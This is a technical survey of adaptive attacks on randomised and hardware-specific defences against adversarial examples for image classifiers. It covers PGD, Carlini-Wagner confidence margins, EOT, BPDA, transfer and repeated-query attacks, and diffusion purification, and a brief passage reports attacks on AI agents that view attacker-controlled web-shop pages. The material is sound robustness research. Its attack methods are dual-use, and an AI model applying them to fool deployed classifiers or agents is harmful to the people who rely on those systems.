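# Adaptive attacks on randomised and device-specific defences against adversarial examples

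## Adversarial examples, random defences and what the attacker may know

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, get it wrong. The input is usually an image. For example, a neural network may recognise a photograph of a stop sign but output "yield sign" after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs for neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since found them in speech recognition, malware detection and many other tasks.

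Some defences aim to make the classifier unpredictable. Some of these draw fresh random noise each time the model processes an input. Others rely on small computing errors that differ between physical devices, so that an adversarial input built on one copy of the model fails on another. Either approach can stop an attacker who works only against an undefended copy of the model. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a much harder test. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider results against non-adaptive attacks of very little use, because later work had quickly overturned most published defences.

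### How an attacker finds the input

Researchers usually define a "slight" change by bounding its size with a norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the $L_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, and $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is an $L_\infty$ distance of 8/255, which lets each pixel value move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. No norm matches human perception, and real attackers need not stay within such a bound. Carlini and colleagues defend the convention by arguing that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

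To search within the budget, most attacks use the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Training computes how the loss changes with the model's weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attack keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and moves the pixels to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the iterative form of this search, projected gradient descent (PGD):

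$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ the true label, $\theta$ the weights and $S$ the set of allowed changes. Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, given by the sign of the gradient. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. *TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge et al., 2020) uses 40 steps of size 0.01 within a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. A pixel whose gradient keeps its sign therefore reaches the edge on the fourth step and stays there. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a quick but weak one-step version, with $\alpha$ equal to the whole budget.

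Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that a model which withstands PGD will withstand any attack that uses only gradients. This assumes that the attacker can get a useful gradient. A randomised classifier returns a different gradient on every call, and a classifier with abrupt steps in its computation may return no useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this effect obfuscated gradients and countered it with two methods. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws, and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces the abrupt steps with a smooth function when computing the gradient.

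PGD as written is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the model and its parameters and can compute gradients directly. A query-based attack needs only the model's outputs. The attacker submits many slightly different inputs and either estimates the gradient from the scores or traces the boundary between two classes using only the labels. Carlini and colleagues estimate that white-box attacks on standard image tasks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while query-based attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. They also observed in 2019 that randomised models were the most common kind on which query-based attacks failed.

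A transfer attack needs neither gradients nor outputs from the victim model. The attacker builds the adversarial example on a surrogate, a model that imitates the victim, and then submits it to the victim. Such attacks often work, even when the two models have different architectures and training data. Defences that vary from device to device rely on adversarial examples failing to transfer, so their measured robustness depends heavily on how researchers test transfer.

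### Why an example that barely works is a weak test of transfer

PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped, and so tends to use up its budget. Other attacks look for the smallest change that flips the label at all. The best known of these minimum-distortion attacks is the Carlini-Wagner attack, introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). In its $L_2$ form it looks for a change $\delta$ that minimises

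$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $t$ is the class the attacker wants, $Z(x')_i$ is the raw score (the logit) that the network gives class $i$, and $c$ is a constant that balances the two terms. The attack searches for the smallest $c$ that produces a success. The confidence margin $\kappa$ sets how far the target class must lead its nearest rival before $f$ stops rewarding further progress. At the default, $\kappa = 0$, a tie is enough. From there on the only remaining pressure is to shrink $\delta$, so the result sits almost exactly on the boundary between two classes.

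Suppose the target class leads by 0.1 on the attacker's copy, and another device computes the same scores with deviations of about 0.5. Those deviations can easily erase the lead and make the example fail, even though the second device may be no harder to fool than the first. With a lead of 20, they would make no difference.

Measurements bear this out. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, two networks each learned handwritten digits from half of the training data, and the share of examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily with $\kappa$ until it levelled off near 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. When the second network had a defence called defensive distillation, full transfer required $\kappa = 40$. An evaluator who stopped at 20 would have credited the defence with protection that a larger margin removes. Ravikumar and colleagues compared several attacks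 between CIFAR-10 networks of one architecture (ResNet18) that differed only in the random seed used in training. They did so once for networks trained with the optimiser SGD and once for networks trained with another, Adam:

| Attack | Transfer, SGD | Mean $L_2$ change, SGD | Transfer, Adam | Mean $L_2$ change, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 89.9% | 1.409 | 98.2% | 1.430 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 3.9% | 0.178 | 3.1% | 0.141 |
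| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 82.9% | 0.991 | 25.1% | 0.265 |
| DeepFool (minimum distortion) | 5.5% | 0.413 | 3.7% | 0.283 |

None of these networks had a defence. Anyone who tested only with DeepFool or with Carlini-Wagner at $\kappa = 0$ could wrongly conclude that a new random seed blocks about 95% of attacks, when it blocks very few PGD attacks. In the Adam column, $\kappa = 30$ achieved much less, probably because $\kappa$ is measured in logits, whose scale differs between networks, and the Adam-trained networks reached a lead of 30 after a much smaller change to the image. The margin therefore has to suit the model under attack.

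The pattern also appears in audio. In *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech recognition, low-confidence adversarial examples transferred 6.5% of the time and high-confidence ones 40%, in the setting most favourable to transfer. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) describes a similar weakness in a detection scheme, which had high reported detection rates but failed once the attacker raised $\kappa$ or the perturbation budget, with little visible distortion.

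Transfer depends on more than confidence. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived three quantities that govern it: the size of the victim's input gradients, the alignment between the surrogate's gradients and the victim's, and the variability of the surrogate's loss. Alignment is the main concern for defences that differ only by device, because two chips that run the same trained weights with a few different errors probably have gradients that point in much the same direction, more so than two networks trained separately.

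### Randomness per run and per device

The two kinds of randomness give the attacker different problems. Per-run randomness is noise drawn afresh each time the model processes an input. For example, a classifier might add a new random number to every pixel before classifying an image, so the same photograph could score 0.71 for "cat" on one run and 0.66 on the next. Nobody can predict the next draw, but an attacker who knows the distribution can generate thousands of draws on their own computer.

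Per-device randomness consists of deviations that differ between devices but stay largely fixed within one. For example, when two chips of the same model run the same network, one multiplier may tend to return a wrong bit on the first chip but work on the second, where a different multiplier fails. The first chip then makes much the same errors each time it processes a given photograph, and these differ from the second chip's errors. A device's error profile describes where, how often and how strongly it computes wrongly. An attacker who learns the profile of the victim device, the one he wants to fool, can keep using that knowledge.

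Chips of one design differ because factories cannot make identical transistors. The length, width and insulating-layer thickness of each transistor vary a little, and the variation matters more as transistors shrink. It does not normally change the output of ordinary digital chips, because designers leave enough voltage and time for even a slow transistor to deliver the right bit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows this with a language model run ten times on each of seven types of graphics processor. The model's internal values were identical in every run on a given type. They were also identical across three separate products built on one architecture, and differed only between architectures.

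Those differences can still change a label if the input lies close enough to a boundary. *iNNformant* (2021) presents images whose predicted class depends on the processor's microarchitecture, the internal design shared by a generation of chips. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) describes a related experiment, in which running the same program and network on 75 machines gave up to 26 distinct sets of outputs, grouped by the instructions the processors support. So rounding alone may make a minimum-distortion example fail on another type of machine, though it would not do so on another machine of the same type.

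A defender who wants individual devices to compute differently has to give up the safety margin or use hardware that never had one. Undervolting gives up the margin by running a chip slightly below its safe voltage. Signals slow down, and those on the slowest paths arrive too late, which causes bit flips. The slowest paths lie in different places on each chip. *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues, 2021) relies on the resulting errors varying between chips and recurring within one. Analog circuits have no such margin. They represent numbers as voltages or currents, so small physical differences directly change the result.

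### Four levels of access

The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge run from white-box through grey-box and black-box to no-box, the case of an attacker with neither knowledge of the model nor direct access to it, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) sets them out. They fit device-specific defences badly. An attacker may hold every weight of the network and still not know how the victim device errs. Four levels describe the situation better:

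| Access | What the attacker has | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Design only | A description of the defence and its typical errors, usually with the network and its weights | The error profile of any real device |
| Second device | The design, plus a device with the same defence that is not the victim | The victim's own error profile |
| Queries to the victim | The design, plus the victim's outputs for inputs of the attacker's choice | The profile, except for what the outputs reveal |
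| Full access | The victim device itself, to measure or to run the attack on | Only the per-run noise still to come |

An attacker who knows only the design can simulate many devices and look for an example that fools most of them. With a second device, the attacker can work with real faults instead of simulated ones, although those faults differ from the victim's. This is the easiest additional access to get for a mass-market product, because the attacker can buy one. Neither querying the victim nor having a second device is clearly stronger, and a capable attacker would do both, building candidate examples on the second device and trying them on the victim. With full access, the attacker can run a hardware-in-the-loop attack, in which the target hardware runs the model while the attacker constructs the example.

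Most of these distinctions disappear when the only randomness is drawn afresh on each run. Every copy draws from the same distribution, so an attacker can learn as much from a second device as from the victim device. Athalye and colleagues accordingly define white-box access to a randomised classifier as full knowledge of the network, the defence and the distribution of its noise, but not the particular draw.

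### Secret designs and secret keys

Cryptographers long ago stopped relying on keeping the design of a defence secret. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. Designs leak because employees leave, laboratories examine products and researchers publish. The owner can change a key, which is a small piece of information, but a design is hard to change once thousands of devices use it.

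Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers and set two conditions for any secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. Noise drawn fresh for each input qualifies, provided the attacker may know the distribution. Their counterexample is a single random vector added to every output of the network, which an attacker can recover by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A defence that meets both conditions can still be weak. They also warn that a huge number of possible random draws may not make an attack much harder, because an input that works across a moderate number of draws will often work on new ones.

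Some researchers have built explicit keys into classifiers. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, assume an attacker who knows the architecture and the data, sees the outputs and lacks only the key. The scheme in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) scrambles each image with a key that the owner can replace by retraining the model. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which embeds keys in the network itself, concedes that cost makes an individual key for every unit impractical in products that sell for a few dollars.

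Manufacturing variation appears to solve that problem because it gives every chip its own error profile at no extra cost, but the profile has weaknesses as a key. If it leaks, the chip's owner can at best change the operating conditions or replace the hardware. The defence also depends on the profile affecting the outputs, so queries may reveal some of it, and experiments are needed to measure how much.

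### What the studies measure

Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker has altered them. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The two often have different denominators, so they need not add up to 100% even for the same experiment. Suppose a second device and the victim both classify the same 900 of 1,000 images correctly. An attacker alters those 900 and fools the second device with 800 of them, and 400 of the 800 also fool the victim. The victim's accuracy under attack is 50%, since it still classifies 500 of the 1,000 images correctly. The attack success rate is 44% of the 900 attempts, or 50% of the 800 that fooled the second device. Ravikumar and colleagues use the latter definition for transfer. If the attacker wanted one particular wrong class and got it 90 times, the targeted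 success rate over the 900 attempts is 10%.

Defences that reject suspicious inputs need other measures. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that the system flags, and the benign acceptance rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it lets through. The two rates need to be read together, since a system that flags every input detects all attacks but accepts no ordinary inputs. Majumdar and colleagues call benign acceptance the "true positive rate", a term that most readers would take to mean the share of attacks caught. Detection also differs from accuracy because the system refuses to label a flagged input, and a classifier in a moving car may not be able to refuse.

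Even studies that use the same measure may differ in dataset, budget or value of $\kappa$. All the figures also depend on the attack. A measured success rate is a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the model's robustness. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for curves of success against budget, extended until the attack succeeds every time. If the attack never reaches that point, however large the permitted change, it is faulty, and its failure at small budgets is no evidence that the defence works.

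## Random input transformations and the obfuscated-gradient attacks

Several defences from 2018 randomly change an image before or while the network classifies it, drawing new randomness on each run. Their designers hoped that a random shift or blur would disrupt an adversarial change tuned pixel by pixel but leave the image recognisable. The attacks that broke them can be adapted to defences whose noise comes from hardware.

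Xie and colleagues proposed one of the simplest random input transformations. Their defence rescales a 299 × 299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. Guo and colleagues tested five transformations: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, dropping random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly, and rebuilding the image from patches of clean photographs. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), by Dhillon and colleagues, randomises the network instead of the image. It sets random neurons in each layer to zero, with odds that depend on how strongly each neuron responded, and scales up the rest to compensate.

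All three defences appeared at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences there that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and attacked each under the conditions its designers had set. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. For the randomised defences the results were:

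| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Input transformations (strongest version) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| SAP | CIFAR-10 | one-step attacks only | 0% |

The attacks used perturbation budgets no larger than the designers' own. For resizing and padding and for SAP, the budget was an $L_\infty$ distance of about 8/255.

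### Three ways to hide a gradient

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradient. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because a step in the computation, such as rounding, has no useful slope. Stochastic gradients depend on the random draw, so a single draw gives a poor estimate of the direction that works on average. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in sequence. For example, if each of 100 passes multiplies the gradient by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it remains. A defence can combine these effects, as when rebuilding an image from randomly chosen patches gives gradients that are both shattered and stochastic.

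The same paper lists five warning signs that an attack is failing because of poor gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Attacks without gradients, such as transfer attacks, succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

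None of these signs could appear if the attack were working well. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that does worse must be going in the wrong direction. One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, showed this sign in its designers' own results. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training (training the network on adversarial examples) and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% on examples transferred from another model. A better white-box attack reduced accuracy to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone. A defence that shows none of these signs may still have obfuscated gradients.

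### Averaging over the noise

Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who knew about the random resizing. Their strongest attack looked for a change to the image that worked across a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and it left accuracy at 32.8% on images the classifier had originally got right. They dismissed an attack over many more sizes and positions as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack was weak because it had overfitted to the fixed set. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead draws new sizes and positions at every step.

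To derive it, let $t$ be a random transformation and $L$ the loss. The attacker wants an image $x'$ whose loss is high on average over the defence's random choices:

$$J(x') = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(f(t(x')), y)\right] = \sum_i p_i\, L(f(t_i(x')), y)$$

The sum on the right runs over every possible transformation $t_i$, each with probability $p_i$. These probabilities do not depend on the image, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

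$$\nabla J(x') = \sum_i p_i \nabla L(f(t_i(x')), y) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\nabla L(f(t(x')), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla L(f(t_j(x')), y)$$

The gradient of the expectation equals the expectation of the gradient, so the attacker can estimate it by averaging the gradients from $k$ random draws. This equality also holds for continuous noise under mild conditions. SAP's sampling probabilities depend on the neurons' activations and therefore on the image, so the simple average omits a term, although the attack still worked on SAP.

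Combined with PGD, the loop is:

1. Start from the original image or a random point within the budget.
2. Draw $k$ new random transformations.
3. Apply each one to the current image, run the network, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
4. Average the $k$ gradients.
5. Take one PGD step, using the average as the gradient.
6. Repeat from step 2, often for hundreds of steps, then test the result on draws that the attack has not used.

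The number of draws matters because of noise. Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is +0.2, and single draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. Four draws might give 1.3, −0.8, 0.6 and −0.3. Two of these have the wrong sign, but their average is +0.2. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of $k$. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the results are:

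| Draws per step | Typical error of the average | Chance that the sign is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 74% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 98% |

An attack that estimates the gradient from a single random draw moves the pixel the wrong way 42% of the time. Cutting the estimate's error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as much computation.

Ten draws per step were enough against SAP. Against random resizing and padding, the attack reached its chosen wrong class every time, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the classifier erred on all ten runs. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a similar result for networks that label every pixel of a scene. Averaging the attack over ten draws removed most of the protection that random transformations had first appeared to give.

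Ten random draws per attack step are not always enough to evaluate a randomised defence. *DRIFT* (2025) reports a defence's accuracy under attacks with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by about 6 points at a budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at 8/255. At the larger budget, going from 10 to 20 alone lowered it by 6.34 points, so even 20 draws may overstate the defence's robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend first checking that the attack succeeds with the randomness fixed to one draw. If it fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it. Once it succeeds, they recommend gradually switching the randomness back on.

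### Getting a gradient through a step that has none

Averaging does not help with rounding or JPEG compression, where every gradient may be zero. For example, if a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, 0.47 becomes 0.5. Moving the pixel to 0.471 or 0.469 does not change what the network receives, so the computed gradient is zero, even though a larger move to 0.44 would change the rounded value to 0.4.

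Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with this in three steps. The attacker first runs the real defence forward, so the network receives 0.5 and produces its actual output. Next, the attacker computes how the loss would change if the network's input moved away from 0.5. Finally, the attacker pretends that the rounding was not there and applies that gradient directly to the original pixel at 0.47. If the gradient says that a lower value would raise the loss, the pixel moves down, and after a few steps it passes 0.45 and the rounded value drops to 0.4. For a defence $g$ whose output resembles its input, the approximation is

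$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The substitute need not be the identity. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a smooth ramp. They found it important to use the substitute only on the backward pass. When they also used it on the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely, because it was then attacking a different classifier. BPDA needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, because each step is slightly wrong. For a defence that is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker runs the real defence $k$ times, computes a BPDA gradient for each run and averages the gradients.

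Simple input transformations remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests them on AI agents that view web-shop pages containing attacker-controlled content. Against an attacker unaware of the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with Gaussian noise. Adaptive attacks, using BPDA against the compression and EOT against the noise, lowered these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, so the margins of error are wide. The EOT attack used only two noise draws per step, so an attacker using more draws might lower accuracy further.

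### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff and colleagues responded in 2019 by using far more randomness. Their Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random selection of image transformations in random order and with random strength. A single run may rotate the image, shift its colours, blur it and compress it. Raff and colleagues reported accuracy under attack 24 times higher than that of earlier defences. Their adaptive attacks used both EOT and BPDA. For BPDA, they trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and took gradients from that network.

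Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested how good those gradients were. They rebuilt BaRT, because the original code was not public, and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. The attacks differed only in how they obtained gradients:

| Gradients | Accuracy, 26 transformations | Accuracy, only the 21 differentiable ones |
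|---|---|---|
| Mostly from imitation networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact wherever possible | 25.24% | 26.06% |

Attacks using the trained imitations did worse than attacks that ignored the transformations. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network could depend only on input pixels within about 11 positions of it, but a crop can move content much further in an image 224 pixels wide. BaRT also chains several transformations, so one bad approximation can ruin the gradient for the whole chain. The quality of the substitute therefore limits how well BPDA works, and a failed BPDA attack is weak evidence that a defence is effective.

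Sitawarin and colleagues then built their own version using only differentiable transformations and automatically tuned it to be as robust as possible. Attacks could now use exact gradients, so the remaining obstacle was randomness. A standard EOT attack reduced accuracy from 89.04% to 70.79%, and their improved attack reduced it to 6.34%.

Most of that difference comes from gradient noise. Standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. The improved attack averages the network's raw scores first and then increases the top wrong class's lead over the correct class, which gives less noisy gradients. It also gives more weight to the parts of the gradient that vary least between draws, and uses momentum to average gradients over earlier steps as well as over draws. All three changes mattered. The new momentum method without the new loss left accuracy at 23%, and the other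 two changes without momentum left it at 51%. The full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its success levelled off.

AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, left the same defence with 85.46% accuracy. It usually stops as soon as the label changes, which may happen by chance on a randomised classifier. On CIFAR-10 the improved attack made much less difference, reducing accuracy to 29.91%, compared with 33.83% for standard EOT. Standard EOT can therefore be nearly sufficient on one dataset but badly misleading on another.

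These experiments leave open whether the non-differentiable parts of BaRT protect it. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) attacked the original design with those parts included, also combining EOT with momentum. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.4% with one transformation per image, 15.0% with five and 43.5% with ten. The strongest run in their comparison reduced accuracy with ten transformations to 23.2%. More transformations therefore make the attack harder, but they also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, from 98.4% with one to 92.5% with ten.

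### Trying again

Per-run randomness also lets the attacker submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier makes a mistake, which requires no gradients. Suppose a randomised classifier labels an adversarial image correctly 90% of the time. If the draws are independent, it labels the image correctly on all $N$ tries with probability $0.9^N$, which is about 35% for 10 tries and 10% for 22. An attacker who needs only one mistake therefore succeeds about 90% of the time with 22 tries.

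A deterministic classifier resists repeated attempts better than a randomised one with the same average accuracy. A deterministic classifier that is right on 90 of 100 adversarial images remains right on those 90 however often the attacker resubmits them. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the weakness of random defences to repeated attempts the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. It matters most where attackers can easily retry, as with a spam filter, and least where a system locks the user out after a few attempts. Resubmitting an image to the same device does not help the attacker if the noise is fixed within that device.

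Repeated queries also help an attacker who sees only the model's scores, because averaging the scores for one input cancels the noise. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports a query-based attack that uses this averaging and succeeds almost 80% of the time against one older random-noise defence and 70% against two others. The paper's own defence, which multiplies all the scores by the same positive random factor, resists this attack much better. But this scaling never changes which class scores highest, so it gives no protection against query-based attacks that use only the label.

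### Judging the averaged decision

The defender can also average, by taking a majority vote over several fresh draws. With 11 draws, the error rate on the image above drops from 10% to about 0.03%, and ten tries then succeed only about 0.3% of the time. Borderline images need more draws. If the network classifies an image correctly on 60% of draws, a vote among 11 is still wrong about 25% of the time, compared with about 0.6% for a vote among 151. Voting does not help with images that the network misclassifies on most draws, which are the images EOT searches for.

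Randomness in a defence affects how researchers should count successful attacks. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) argue in *Stochastic Security* that a fair test must use the averaged decision, because otherwise an evaluator may call an image adversarial when the classifier had an unlucky draw. In their experiments, many images changed label from one evaluation to the next with about 10 draws but were consistently classified correctly with about 150. Sitawarin and colleagues dealt with the same problem by testing each finished example on ten new runs and reporting the average. Counting any single error is also legitimate if the attacker can retry, but it measures whether any attempt succeeds rather than average performance.

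Randomised smoothing turns the averaged decision into a mathematical guarantee. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. It may decline to answer if the vote is close. Let $p_A$ be the share of all possible noisy copies that get the winning label, and $p_B$ the share that get the runner-up. Then no change to the image with an $L_2$ size below

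$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the winner. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the guaranteed radius is 0.64. The reason is that the noisy copies of the original and of the altered image form two clouds of points. If the change is small compared with the noise, the clouds overlap so much that the vote cannot swing far.

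This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the network, the value of $\sigma$ and the whole method, and it covers any attack, including future ones. Experiments by Lucas and colleagues suggest that the protection comes from averaging and that unpredictability adds little. They compared smoothing with a version that reused the same noise for every image, and the two were equally robust to PGD when they averaged over about five or more noisy copies.

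The guarantee covers only changes smaller than $R$. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 gives a change with an $L_2$ size of about 1.74, far outside the radius in the example. The defender also has to estimate $p_A$ from samples, so the certificate has a small probability of being wrong, and certifying an image takes thousands of runs of the network.

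### Diffusion purification

The most prominent recent defence of this type is diffusion purification. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise step by step. The defence adds enough noise to an incoming image to mask an adversarial change, but not enough to hide the subject. The model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues reported in 2022 that their version, DiffPure, reached 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack with a budget of 8/255.

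The attacker has to compute a gradient through dozens of denoising steps, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this with an approximation, but later evaluations found that it had made the attack too weak. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports 46.88% for the same defence, and *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% using full gradients, more attack steps and more EOT draws. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) had already questioned whether the approximation was reliable.

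Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, solve the memory problem by saving only the intermediate images and recomputing each step when they need its gradient. This takes about twice as long but keeps memory use constant. With 20 draws per step, their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 42.75%, whereas an attack using BPDA and EOT left it at 86.08%, so BPDA was nearly useless here. They also retested the energy-based purification that Hill and colleagues proposed in 2020, which runs 1,500 random steps per image. Its published accuracy under BPDA and EOT was 54.90%, and exact gradients reduced it to 6.08%. The exact-gradient test used a retrained version with smoother components, but BPDA gave similar results on both versions, so the exact gradients probably caused the drop.

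Errors in attack code made some earlier results look better for the defence. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) identified several, including rounding differences between the forward and backward passes and paths that the gradient computation left out. Restoring the missing paths reduced the reported robust accuracy of MimicDiffusion, a purification method, from more than 92% to about 26% to 28% under majority vote.

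Evaluations can also underestimate a defence. When Du and colleagues rechecked examples from the DiffAttack method with 50 fresh runs each, the defence scored 61.57%, well above the published 46.88%, because some of the attack's apparent successes had been due to chance.

Recent figures for diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 therefore depend heavily on the rule for counting. The table includes results from Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, who used a different version of the defence, so the rows are only roughly comparable:

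| Evaluation | The defence succeeds if | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yuezhang and Wei | one run with fresh noise is right | 59.3% |
| Du and colleagues | the average of 50 runs is right | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | the majority of 10 runs is right | 39.45% |
| Yuezhang and Wei | one run is right, with noise the attacker knows | 23.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues | all 10 runs are right | 17.19% |

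The gap between 59.3% and 23.7% shows how much the noise itself hinders the attacker. Yuezhang and Wei describe EOT as a kind of transfer attack, in which each noise draw acts as a separate model. When they built examples on one fixed draw and tested them on another, the defence kept 77.4%. The changes that worked for the two draws had a correlation of only 0.08, and EOT raised the correlation with the best attack on a given draw only to 0.17. They treat 23.7% as the defence's real robustness and the rest as an effect of poor gradients. That is a fair estimate for noise that stays fixed and leaks, but it may be too harsh for noise that is fresh each time, since no attacker can know the next draw.

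Lucas and colleagues had earlier reached a different conclusion from a similar experiment. DiffPure kept 67% with fixed noise and 88% with random noise, and they attributed most of its robustness to the denoising. But they used the original attack code, which approximates the gradients. Better gradients probably explain why the later figure for fixed noise is so much lower.

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) suggested that averaging is part of the problem, because gradients from different draws can point in conflicting directions. Their attack concentrates on the more vulnerable draws. Kassis and colleagues reimplemented it with corrected gradients and found almost no advantage over ordinary averaging under majority vote (38.28% compared with 39.45%, a difference of three images out of 256).

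They had more success with a low-frequency attack, which alters neighbouring pixels together. The added noise hides such changes less well. The attack also limits the change by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3% or less, even with a majority vote over 128 runs. The attack permits different changes from those allowed at 8/255, so the two results are consistent, but the roughly 40% accuracy that remained at 8/255 does not extend to other changes that are hard to see. That 40% is also not high for the budget. An adversarially trained network from 2019, with no randomness, kept 62.5% under PGD in a comparison that Hill and colleagues published.

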